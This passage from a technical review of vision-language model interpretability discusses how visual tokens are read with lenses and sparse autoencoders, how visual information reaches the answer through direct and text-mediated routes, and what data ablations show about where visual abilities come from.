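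EmbeddingLens does much worse on some other models. In a model that joins SigLIP to Qwen2-7B, it returns "There", "div" and "-cut" for a patch at the same layer, while the LatentLens phrases are all about a framed drawing or pencil sketch.

A different weakness of LogitLens is that it tends to return words that might come next, because it uses the output matrix, which serves to choose the next word. On a patch showing the printed word "couch", LogitLens returns "potato", while LatentLens returns "couch".

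### How many tokens have a name

Krojer and colleagues compared the lenses on 15 models. They built nine by pairing three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and training only the connector. The other six were published models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. To collect references for LatentLens, they ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a set of annotated photographs, through each language model and saved vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary entry per layer.

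GPT-5 judged the results. It received the image with a box around the patch and its immediate neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the five words the lens had returned. A token counted as "interpretable" if at least one of the five words named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image.

By this standard, LatentLens made an average of 68% of visual tokens interpretable across models and layers, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for LogitLens. In the nine purpose-built models, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% from the first layer to the last. LogitLens was below 25% in the early layers and reached 60–80% near the end of the OLMo models. Tuned Lens, which trains a small correction for LogitLens at each layer, scored lower than LogitLens in three of the four models tested. LatentLens's results varied more on the published models,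 reaching 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

### What the judge counts as a match

The researchers checked the judge against their own labels on 1,020 cases and found 84.4% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa of 0.68 implies that chance agreement was about 51% and that observed agreement was roughly two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. This is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the standard much as people would, but the standard is generous.

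One of the training experiments shows how generous the test for interpretability is. The researchers trained a connector to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, and about 38% of its visual tokens still counted as interpretable because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". LatentLens also has an advantage over the other lenses because all its references come from descriptions of photographs, while a language model's vocabulary is full of code fragments and word-pieces. But this advantage alone can't explain the result, because the same lens with the same references scored about 12% after only 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little.

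Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found much lower numbers with a stricter test in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* They used a lens similar to EmbeddingLens but required the object's annotated name to appear among the top five words. Only about 2% of the visual tokens inside an object's bounding box passed at the language model's input, rising to about 10% after the seventh layer. A token on a car that yields "wheel" or "red" would fail, so the test surely misses some meaningful matches. The share of interpretable tokens depends heavily on the rule for counting them, so the 68% is more useful for comparing lenses than for measuring how much the tokens contain.

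The word read from a visual token may also describe something elsewhere in the image. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found the visual token that responded most strongly to each object's name and checked whether it lay within the object's box. In models built on the small language model Gemma-2-2B, it did 92.7% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20.1% with CLIP. Although they used sparse autoencoders rather than the lenses, the result suggests that words read from CLIP's tokens may not describe those tokens' own patches. The judge's rule hides such errors because it accepts words for things elsewhere in the image.

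### Early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens can match a visual token with text from any saved layer, so it also shows which stage of text processing the token most resembles. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input were closer to text from the middle of the network than to text from the first layers, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap. Most of the nearest neighbours of the input tokens came from layer 8 with SigLIP and OLMo-7B, while with SigLIP and Qwen2-7B most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens came from. All six published models also showed the leap. The exact layer is uncertain because the researchers saved no text vectors between layers 8 and 16.

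This is probably because an image patch has already exchanged information with other patches in an encoder, while a word's input embedding contains no context yet. Text vectors therefore change quickly, and their cosine similarity to their own input often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. In the purpose-built models, the similarity for visual tokens often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers.

Visual tokens may also be stable because their vectors are long, often 10 to 100 times as long as those of text tokens. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. An update of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns one of length 1 by 45 degrees and one of length 20 by less than 3 degrees. When Fan and colleagues shrank the visual vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much as they change text, and the model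 understood images less well. They infer that the connector learns to produce long vectors so that visual tokens pass through the early layers nearly intact.

### What in the training makes tokens nameable

Krojer and colleagues retrained the pairing of CLIP and OLMo-7B, changing one thing at a time. The last column gives the number of top-five neighbours that each version shared with the original:

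| Change in training | Interpretable tokens | Shared neighbours (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear connector instead of three layers | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| "Top" or "bottom" task, language model frozen | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| "Top" or "bottom" task, language model trained | 42.1% | 0.0 |

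A linear connector does as well as one with three layers, and short captions do nearly as well as long ones. The choice of task matters far more. Krojer and colleagues conclude that nameable tokens depend on a language-based objective such as captioning. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of language, because each answer in the location task also requires only one bit of information. A task whose answers are rich in information but aren't descriptions would separate the effect of language from that of the amount of information.

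The exact phrase a lens returns also depends partly on the random seed used in training. Two connectors trained in the same way but with different seeds share only half their top neighbours, although the words that differ tend to be related.

During training, visual tokens become interpretable first at the language model's input. After 8,000 training examples, 67% of them were interpretable in the first two layers tested, but only 17% in the deeper ones. After 48,000 examples, about 75% were interpretable in all the layers tested.

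### Why sparse autoencoders show alignment later

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the claim that visual tokens resemble text from the start. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B with a linear connector. They examined the visual tokens using sparse autoencoders that others had trained on the language model's text vectors.

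A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features:

$$h \approx \hat{h} = b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a feature, $a_k$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant vector. Training reduces the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ while penalising the use of many features at once. A language model then writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it. Since Gemma's weights never changed, a dictionary built from text still applied to image inputs.

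Venhoff and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on visual tokens and the share of features those tokens activated. They also asked GPT-4o whether any of the three strongest features matched something in the image. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the error was high, too many features were active and few feature descriptions matched the image. They concluded that visual tokens are misaligned with the early layers.

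Both results can be true, because each autoencoder is trained on text from only one layer. If visual tokens at layer 1 resemble text at layer 8, an autoencoder for layer 1 will reconstruct them badly, while LatentLens can find the match at layer 8. Vector length may also contribute to the poor reconstruction, since a vector ten times longer with the same relative error has 100 times the squared error. A large number of active features may partly reflect how much a patch contains. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports 300–700 active features per patch in autoencoders trained on CLIP itself, 3 to 14 times as many as for words in the language model GPT-2.

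Late alignment isn't universal either. Kravets and colleagues reproduced it in two Gemma models, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B the visual tokens fit the text dictionaries poorly at every depth. LatentLens had found that most visual tokens in the closely related LLaMA3-8B could be described in words, so a poor fit to a dictionary doesn't mean that a token has no counterpart in text.

Kravets and colleagues then made the fit part of the connector's training by adding the reconstruction error to the usual loss on words:

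$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(h^l) - h^l \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of constrained layers and $\mathrm{SAE}_l(h^l)$ is the reconstruction of the visual token at layer $l$. With the constraint, visual tokens fitted the dictionaries from the first layer onward, and the rate at which feature descriptions matched the image roughly tripled with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B. Benchmark scores did not reliably improve. They generally fell slightly with Gemma-2-2B and rose on most tests with LLaMA-3.1-8B, while the change with Gemma-2-9B depended on the encoder.

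Feature descriptions also need caution, because good scores on tests of features are weak evidence that training has recovered the features the language model itself uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with versions that had some parts frozen instead of trained. The best frozen versions scored within 10% of the fully trained ones on tests of whether single features or small groups of them identify a concept, and did about as well on a test of editing the model.

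### A name is no proof of use

Like a probe, a lens can pick up information that the model ignores. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the information in their descriptions affects the model's output. They tried erasing either the nameable or the unnameable tokens to see which harmed captions more, but left out the results because some language models behaved so erratically. Their other data give a reason to doubt that the model uses this information. Tokens from DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, yet the models built on DINOv2 averaged 4.4 out of 10 for their captions, against 6.8 for the others.

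Stronger evidence comes from changing what a token appears to name and checking whether the answer changes too. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) began with the attention heads that models use to read printed text. Each layer has many attention heads, which copy information from the positions they attend to. When the researchers disabled the 10% of heads most involved in transcription, it failed completely in each of four models. The same heads also describe ordinary objects. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers".

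Feucht and colleagues combined the weights of these heads into one matrix, $L$, which converts a visual token into what the heads would output if they attended to it. Applying LogitLens to the result gives recognisable words from the input layer onwards, which is further evidence of early alignment. Judged similarly, this lens did about as well as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one of the models where LatentLens does poorly.

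Running the matrix approximately backwards gives a direction $v$ for any single-token word, which allows an edit:

$$h' = h - \lambda v_{\text{old}} + \alpha \lambda v_{\text{new}}$$

$\lambda$ measures how strongly the token contains the old concept, so tokens without that concept barely change. After the researchers replaced "tractor" with "revolver" throughout one photograph's visual tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver modified to look like a classic car. The edit had not removed the wheels, number plate or driver, so the description still had to account for them.

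This shows that the directions behind the words can determine what the model describes, but not that they do so at ordinary strength, because the edits worked best when they added the new concept more strongly than the old one had been present ($\alpha$ was 4 in the tractor example). Kravets and colleagues, working with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, used text features to replace one object with another in 100 photographs. The edit succeeded in 87 when the connector had learned to fit the text dictionaries, and in 3 when it had not. Success in the first model is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary connector's tokens work.

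### Why a simple connector can be enough

The most useful finding for builders is that a linear map can place image patches near text with a related meaning, even when the encoder was trained without text, as DINOv2 was. The encoder and the language model must already organise much of what they represent in similar ways. The connector then has to translate between them, which takes far less training than learning to recognise objects. Text vectors from the language model's middle layers are also an easier target than single dictionary words, because they already combine a thing with its surroundings, as a patch's vector does.

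This explains why a simple connector can work, but it doesn't show whether a more elaborate one would work better. Krojer and colleagues report how nameable the tokens were with a linear connector, but not how good the captions were. The model that Venhoff and colleagues built scored 39.6% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.0%. LLaVA's language model is larger and was trained on images, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the connector.

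Because visual tokens resemble middle-layer text, they may be able to skip the language model's early layers, which would save computation. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that do this. With entry at layers 4, 5 and 6, the average score across their benchmarks was 53.2, 53.3 and 52.9, compared with 52.7 for the standard model. Entry at layer 10 lowered it to 51.3. They also deleted the roughly 30% of visual tokens that barely varied between images and had no recognisable meaning, which raised the standard model's average to 53.7. Deleting as many of the remaining tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. The gains are small and come from one older model, but both changes save computation even if scores don't rise.

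## Tracing how visual information reaches the answer

Fan and colleagues deleted nearly a third of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens without lowering its scores, so the model evidently doesn't need all of them. Which tokens it needs, and until which layer, depends on how visual information reaches the last position of the input, where the model produces the first word of its answer. Only attention moves information between positions, which leaves two main routes. The last position can attend to the visual tokens directly, or it can attend to the question's tokens after they have taken up the visual information. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, call these the direct and the text-mediated pathway.

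Earlier studies disagreed about the route visual information takes to the answer. Part of the disagreement comes from their method, attention knockout, which can give different results from causal patching on the same model and task.

### Blocking attention

The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well $j$ matches what $i$ is looking for. The mask $M_{ij}$ is normally 0 for $i$ itself and the positions before it, and $-\infty$ for those after it. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, a masked position gets no weight. Attention knockout extends the mask to a set $r$ of blocked pairs:

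$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } (i,j) \in r \\ M_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To block the direct route, researchers put into $r$ every pair in which $i$ is the last position and $j$ is a visual token. They apply the new mask in some or all layers, rerun the model and measure how much its accuracy, or the probability of its answer, falls.

Knocking out attention to one source also amplifies the others, because the remaining weights must still add up to one. If the last position gave, say, 20% of its attention to the visual tokens, blocking them would raise every other weight by a quarter.

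### Exchanging vectors

Causal patching changes what the tokens contain rather than the attention between them. Researchers choose two images for which the same question has different answers, say a circle and a star. They run the model on the star and save its internal vectors. Then they run it on the circle, replace the vectors of one group of tokens with the saved ones at a chosen layer, and let the later layers run as usual. If the model now answers "star", that group carried information that determined the answer. Tartaglini and colleagues' swaps between scatter plots were patches of this kind.

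Salazar and colleagues measure the effect with a restoration score:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the other image: $p_{\text{original}}$ on the original image, $p_{\text{other}}$ on the other image, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ on the original image after patching. Suppose the model gives "star" a probability of 0.02 on the circle image, 0.92 on the star image and 0.74 on the circle image after patching. The score is then (0.74 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.80, so the patch produced 80% of the change in probability that replacing the image would have produced.

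Repeating the patch at each layer shows when information moves. If patching the visual tokens changes the answer at layer 5 but not at layer 25, the visual information used for the answer must have reached other positions between those layers.

### Three accounts from knockouts

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence for the direct route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first located the information about an object by overwriting visual tokens with an average vector. Overwriting the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in all, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Overwriting 40 random tokens removed it from only 2%.

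They then asked 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and blocked the last position from attending to the same object tokens and their neighbours. The model kept 82% of its correct answers when they blocked layers 15 to 24, and 67% when they blocked every layer. Neo and colleagues conclude that the last position extracts the object's identity directly, in the middle to late layers. The third of answers lost when every layer was blocked supports this, but the model must have reached the other two-thirds by another path, either through the question or through visual tokens elsewhere in the image.

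In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues argue that visual information reaches the answer mainly through the question's tokens. They tested four LLaVA models on six kinds of question about photographs, with about 920 examples of each, and blocked attention in windows of nine layers. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image in the first few layers cut the answer's probability by about 60% on average. Blocking it near layer 10 caused a second drop, which averaged about 21% for four of the six kinds of question.

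Most of the first drop came from patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and most of the second came from the objects themselves. Blocking the last position from the question cut the probability by up to about 30% in the middle layers, while blocking it from the image usually made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues infer that the question's tokens receive information about the general scene, then about the relevant objects, and finally pass the result to the last position.

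These figures aren't directly comparable with Neo and colleagues' percentages. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.36 is a 60% drop, yet the answer may still be the model's first choice. Information can also still pass through the layers outside a blocked nine-layer window, so the test can miss a gradual transfer. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", whereas Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object unaided.

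Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, saw signs of both routes in a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. They asked it to describe about 80 photographs, with and without blocking some tokens from attending to the image, and had GPT-4 compare the objects named in the two descriptions. When the generated words could not attend to the image, the overlap (an F1 score) averaged 0.4. The model still named prominent objects but left out details. For a photograph of a pigeon standing on a bagel, it mentioned the pigeon but not the bagel. When the question's tokens could not attend to the image, the score was zero.

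The researchers conclude that the words "describe the image" come to hold a compressed summary of the picture, and that fine details come straight from the visual tokens. The score of 0.4 is good evidence for the summary, because the generated words had no other access to the picture. The score of zero is harder to interpret. In their examples the model apologised or replied that it had no access to visual content, although the generated words could still attend to every visual token. The model may have needed the question's tokens to detect that there was a picture, whether or not those tokens carried its details.

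### Different tasks, different routes

Salazar and colleagues used causal patching to find which route the model relies on when nothing blocks it. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and they compared three tasks:

- recognition, such as "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- spatial relations, which ask where one object is in relation to another
- localization, which asks where an object is in the image

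Each task had 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes on a white background, with the shape in question above, below, left or right of the centre. Paired images differed only in the shape or only in its position. The researchers also used photographs. For recognition, they took Neo and colleagues' questions and paired images of different objects. For the other two tasks, they mirrored each photograph to swap left and right. They kept only pairs for which the model had answered correctly on both images.

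In one test they patched the question's tokens at every layer, which sets the two routes against each other. The visual tokens come from one image, while the question's tokens hold whatever they absorbed from the other. The answer then shows which source prevails:

| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows question's tokens | Answer follows visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
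| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Localization | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Patching one layer at a time led to the same conclusion. For recognition, patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer, while patching the visual tokens still had an effect deep into the network. For spatial relations, the visual tokens mattered only in the earlier layers, followed by the question's tokens in the middle layers and the last position after that.

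In localization, visual information reached the answer directly for shapes and through the text for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model must find the named object before it can determine its position. This is plausible, but the difference could also come from the number of positions, since the photographs tested only left against right and the shapes had four positions. Adding distractors to the synthetic images would separate the two explanations.

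The wording of the question can also change the route. In the main experiments, the prompt asked for a single word. When it listed the permitted answers instead, patching the question's tokens began to change the answer on the recognition task, across several layers. Accuracy on the synthetic images was 100% either way, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the shift. Perhaps the model uses the listed words to store which option matches the picture. The list didn't change the main route for the other two tasks, and neither did rephrasing the questions. If the effect extends to LLaVA, it would help explain why Zhang and colleagues, whose questions included "wood or metal?", found so little direct reading.

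The pattern holds in larger versions of the model. In Qwen3-VL-32B, recognition followed the visual tokens every time, and spatial relations in photographs followed the question's tokens in 99.1% of pairs. InternVL3.5-4B behaved similarly, though the question's tokens had somewhat weaker effects. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, used the text-mediated route for localization even on synthetic images.

Two other studies fit this division of labour. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models attach an object's position to the word for that object, as they would need to if text mediates spatial relations. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the one to the left or right of another. They patched only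 the last position, using activations from a run with different colours and a question about a different square.

Patching had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour in the original image at the place the other question asked about, so the patch had transferred a place in the row rather than a colour. From layer 23 onwards, the model named the colour from the other image. The last position therefore first holds which square to look at and then obtains that square's colour, which Salazar and colleagues interpret as a direct reading.

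The table would also count information as direct if it passed through one of the input's formatting markers, such as the one that closes the image, because Salazar and colleagues never patched or blocked these. Any such indirect route must operate in late layers, since patching the visual tokens still worked there. The evidence shows that recognition doesn't depend on the question's words, but it doesn't quite show that the last position gets information from the image without an intermediary.

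### The spare route

Salazar and colleagues next tested whether the model could answer through the route that a task doesn't normally use. They gave the model an image of random noise and patched in the question's vectors from a run with the real image. The model answered every question about synthetic images correctly. On photographs, it was right 81.9% of the time for recognition, 94.9% for spatial relations and 95.8% for localization. The question's tokens already held the object's identity, even though the model used the visual tokens instead in the earlier test.

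The experiment also showed a weakness of the restoration score. On synthetic localization, the score was only 0.08 even though accuracy was 100%. The model's first choice was "center" on 399 of 400 images, which left little probability for the right answer. This didn't lower accuracy, which compared only the four permitted positions. "Center" was not one of them, and the right position always ranked highest among the four.

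Knockouts on the same model then gave a very different impression from patching. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers blocked each connection in every layer:

| Task | Images | Last position cannot see image | Question cannot see image | Last position cannot see question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
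| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

In the patching test, recognition followed the visual tokens in nearly every pair, which suggests that the model reads object identity directly from them. Yet blocking the last position's access to the image did not impair recognition, a result that on its own would imply the opposite. Salazar and colleagues explain the contradiction by a fallback in which the model answers from the copy in the question's tokens when the direct route is blocked. A knockout therefore shows what a model can do without a connection, which may differ from what it does when the connection is open.

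"Rerouting" may imply more of a switch than the data support. Both copies are present in every normal run and contain the same information, so the last position might draw on both. Patching makes the copies differ and shows which one the answer follows. This is better evidence about ordinary use than a knockout provides, but the two copies never conflict in practice.

In the knockout table, blocking the last position's access to the question's tokens lowered the score by at most 1.5 points, even though spatial relations depend on those tokens. Salazar and colleagues propose that the information either travelled through the unblocked markers or switched to the direct route, but they don't settle which.

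LLaVA-1.5-7B is harder to explain with the theory. When its question tokens were blocked from attending to the image, its accuracy at naming shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image. Blocking the last position from the image lowered accuracy by half a point. Yet patching had shown recognition taking the direct route in this model too. If so, that route should still have worked when the question tokens were blocked. Perhaps LLaVA's question tokens must attend to the image before the last position can use it. This would resemble the case of InternVL2-76B, whose output denied that there was a picture. A fallback in one model doesn't guarantee one in another, and Zhang and colleagues' reliance on LLaVA models probably contributed to their conclusion.

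### Pruning tokens and redirecting attention

A fallback route for visual information is useful to developers who prune visual tokens to save computation, because it lets a model do without some connections. But developers may test the loss of one connection and then remove more than they tested. Deleting a visual token at some layer hides it from every later position in the sequence, including the question's tokens. Qwen3-VL-4B loses almost nothing when the last position can't see the image, but deleting the image from the first layer onward would block both the direct route to the last position and the route through the question's tokens.

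The layer after which a model's visual tokens can be deleted without harm also depends on the task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this layer in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* by removing all visual tokens after different layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was around layer 20 for general questions and around layer 27 for reading printed text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was around layer 15 and layer 24, respectively.

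Wu and colleagues then compared two schemes that each halve the number of visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both prune tokens in the same way in the early layers, but in the deep layers one deletes every remaining visual token and the other keeps a random few. On MME, a general benchmark of yes/no questions, the two scored almost the same (2,308 and 2,302 points, against 2,313 for the full model). Testing only on MME would have missed the loss on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. On that benchmark, deleting every token gave 75.8% and keeping a few gave 82.8%, against 85.4% for the full model.

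An average can hide the same problem within one benchmark. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2-76B answer follow-up questions using only the tokens of the prompt "describe the image" and the 5% of visual tokens that received the most attention. Average accuracy on ten MME tasks fell from 84.8% to about 81.5%, but accuracy on questions about position fell from 80.0% to 68.3%. With the text tokens alone, the average was 61.0%, where guessing would give 50%, so the image information summarized in the text tokens could not replace the visual tokens.

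The timing of the transfer matters for choosing which image tokens to keep. *When Text Matters* (2026) describes a method that first prunes tokens using the image alone, keeping some extra tokens in reserve. It makes the final choice in the middle of the language model, using attention from the text to the image, because this attention is less informative in the early layers. Wu and colleagues found that in the deep layers, selecting tokens by attention did no better than selecting them at random.

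Whether changing attention corrects errors depends on the route the model actually uses. Some methods strengthen the last position's attention to the image because that attention is so weak. For spatial relations, this would reinforce a route the model barely uses. Salazar and colleagues suggest changing the question's attention to the image, or the last position's attention to the question, but they did not test either.

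Both routes start at the visual tokens, so changing those tokens avoids having to choose between the routes. Cui and colleagues found that information about the order of objects comes mainly from the vision encoder and is spread across background tokens as well as those on the objects. Amplifying this information in all the visual tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' errors on spatial questions about photographs. That figure leaves out any correct answers the change made wrong, which would reduce the net gain.

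## Changing the training data to find where an ability comes from

Cui and colleagues corrected spatial errors by amplifying information that the visual tokens already contained. To find out how training put that information there, researchers train models on different data, keep everything else the same and compare what the models can do. This method, called data ablation, is slow and expensive because every comparison requires more training.

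### Same model, different data

If $S$ is a test score, $A$ the architecture and $B$ the training budget (the number of tokens or examples), the effect of replacing data set $D$ with $D'$ is

$$\Delta = S(A, B, D') - S(A, B, D)$$

Krojer and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they retrained a connector on one-sentence captions.

Keeping the budget fixed is difficult. If researchers remove a million charts from a training set and train on fewer examples, a lower score may reflect the smaller amount of data. If they replace the charts with photographs, the photographs may cause part of the change. Even two runs on identical data rarely end with the same score when their random seeds differ.

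New training data may also resemble the test. If both use the same question templates, the model can learn which answers those templates favour and score higher without using the image any better. Researchers can check for this by measuring the blind baseline (accuracy without the image) before and after the data change.

Counting the examples in a training set is easier than changing them but gives weaker evidence. Chandhok and colleagues linked LLaVA's trouble with dog breeds to the scarcity of breed examples in its fine-tuning data. But breeds also look more alike than common objects do, so they may be harder to identify even with plenty of examples. A data ablation would add examples of some breeds, remove an equal number of other examples, retrain the model and test it on all the breeds. If accuracy improved only on the breeds with added examples, the model had probably lacked their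 names. If it improved on the other breeds too, the model had probably learned to attend to finer detail.

### What a language model learns about images from text

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) used data ablation in *Learning to See Before Seeing* to find out which kinds of text prepare a language model for images. They trained 16 language models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as web pages, code, mathematics, literature or writing about food. They then gave each model the same vision encoder and the same visual training, on a million captions and then 3.5 million instruction examples, about 2 million of which included images. They tested the models on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions about images, knowledge (mainly science and mathematics), reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting and judging depth.

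Web text gave the best results on general questions and reading, while code, mathematics, academic writing, the arts and food did best on vision-centric tasks. To find out why, the researchers had a language model label passages in a pool of 300 billion tokens as reasoning, visual description, both or neither. They then varied the share of each kind while keeping the total at 30 billion tokens. Visual scores rose as the share of reasoning text increased to 75%. A little visual description also helped, but more added almost nothing.

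They also tried 30 mixtures of reasoning text and visual description, and the best average score, 32.7%, came from using 60% of the former and 15% of the latter. The location of this peak is uncertain because every run used the same random seed and the neighbouring mixtures scored 32.6% and 32.5%. There is better evidence that some visual description helps, because mixtures with 15% beat those with 5% at all eight levels of reasoning text, by an average of 0.8 points.

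Han and colleagues then trained two larger models, with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language, with 33% reasoning text. The other used a "balanced" mixture with 52%, which had more code and mathematics and much less literature. After identical visual training, they scored:

| Benchmarks | Language mixture | Balanced mixture | Difference |
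|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | +2.67 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | +0.67 |
| Text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | +2.14 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | +0.28 |
| All 16 | 37.32 | 38.64 | +1.32 |

The balanced mixture did better in every group, but the pattern of gains doesn't fit Han and colleagues' explanation. They argue that reasoning text builds visual reasoning, which they associate with the knowledge and vision-centric tasks, while perception depends more on the encoder and on visual training. But the gains were largest on the general and reading tasks, which they associate with perception. The balanced model was also better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.49 against 8.72 (lower is better). The visual gains could come from the model being better at language in general, and with one run per mixture, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

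The vision-centric scores may also be close to chance. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that random guessing scores 41.8% on CV-Bench, the source of three of the group's five tests. The best of the 16 small models scored just over 42% across the group. The comparison is rough because the other two tests have their own chance levels, but it makes differences of a point or two between sources of text hard to interpret.

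Repeating the experiment with other encoders gives better evidence for the role of reasoning text. As the share of reasoning text in the language model's training data increased, scores on reasoning-heavy tasks rose similarly with each of three encoders that had learned from images in quite different ways. Scores on perception tasks followed no common pattern.

In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues removed visual training data instead of text. Removing the examples that an automated classifier had labelled as perception hurt performance on general questions and reading the most, while removing those labelled as reasoning made only modest differences. They conclude that visual training matters more for perception. But they removed 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, without replacing either, so the larger effect may partly reflect the larger amount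 of data removed.

They also asked the small models to explain their answers and had another language model rate whether the explanations were sound. As the share of code-reasoning text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of explanations rated sound rose from 4.5% to only 9.5%, and the explanations became more than six times as long. The researchers acknowledge that some of the extra length may be a style learned from code.

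### What images change in the language model

Training on images may also improve how a model handles text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models long lists of statements such as "John lives in Mumbai" and asked where one of the people lived. In a harder version, the models first had to identify the person by a favourite food. On one text-only retrieval task, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and the language model Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. Released models differ in much more than their exposure to images, so the researchers looked for the same effect in a small transformer they trained themselves.

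The model's task was to look up an item in two steps. The input might list a red circle and a green triangle, state that item A goes with the circle and item B with the triangle, and end with the question of which item goes with red. After training on text with up to eight objects, the model answered perfectly within that range but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. The researchers continued training with pictures of the shapes in place of the written list, then returned to text. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although they report that no training example contained more than eight objects.

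They attribute the improvement to a change in how the model links a colour to an item. With a positional strategy, the model records that red and the circle both belong to the first pair in the list, then matches their positions. This fails when a list contains positions that never appeared in training. With a symbolic strategy, the model attaches "red" to the circle itself and searches for that content, so the length of the list matters less.

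Buzeta and colleagues distinguished these strategies by causal patching on pairs of inputs for which the strategies would give different answers. In the last layer, the text-trained model used the positional strategy almost entirely, while the image-trained model used mostly the symbolic one. The released Qwen models differed in the same direction. The ratio of symbolic to positional effects was 1.82 in Qwen3 and 2.46 in Qwen3-VL, and the differences were smaller in the two previous generations.

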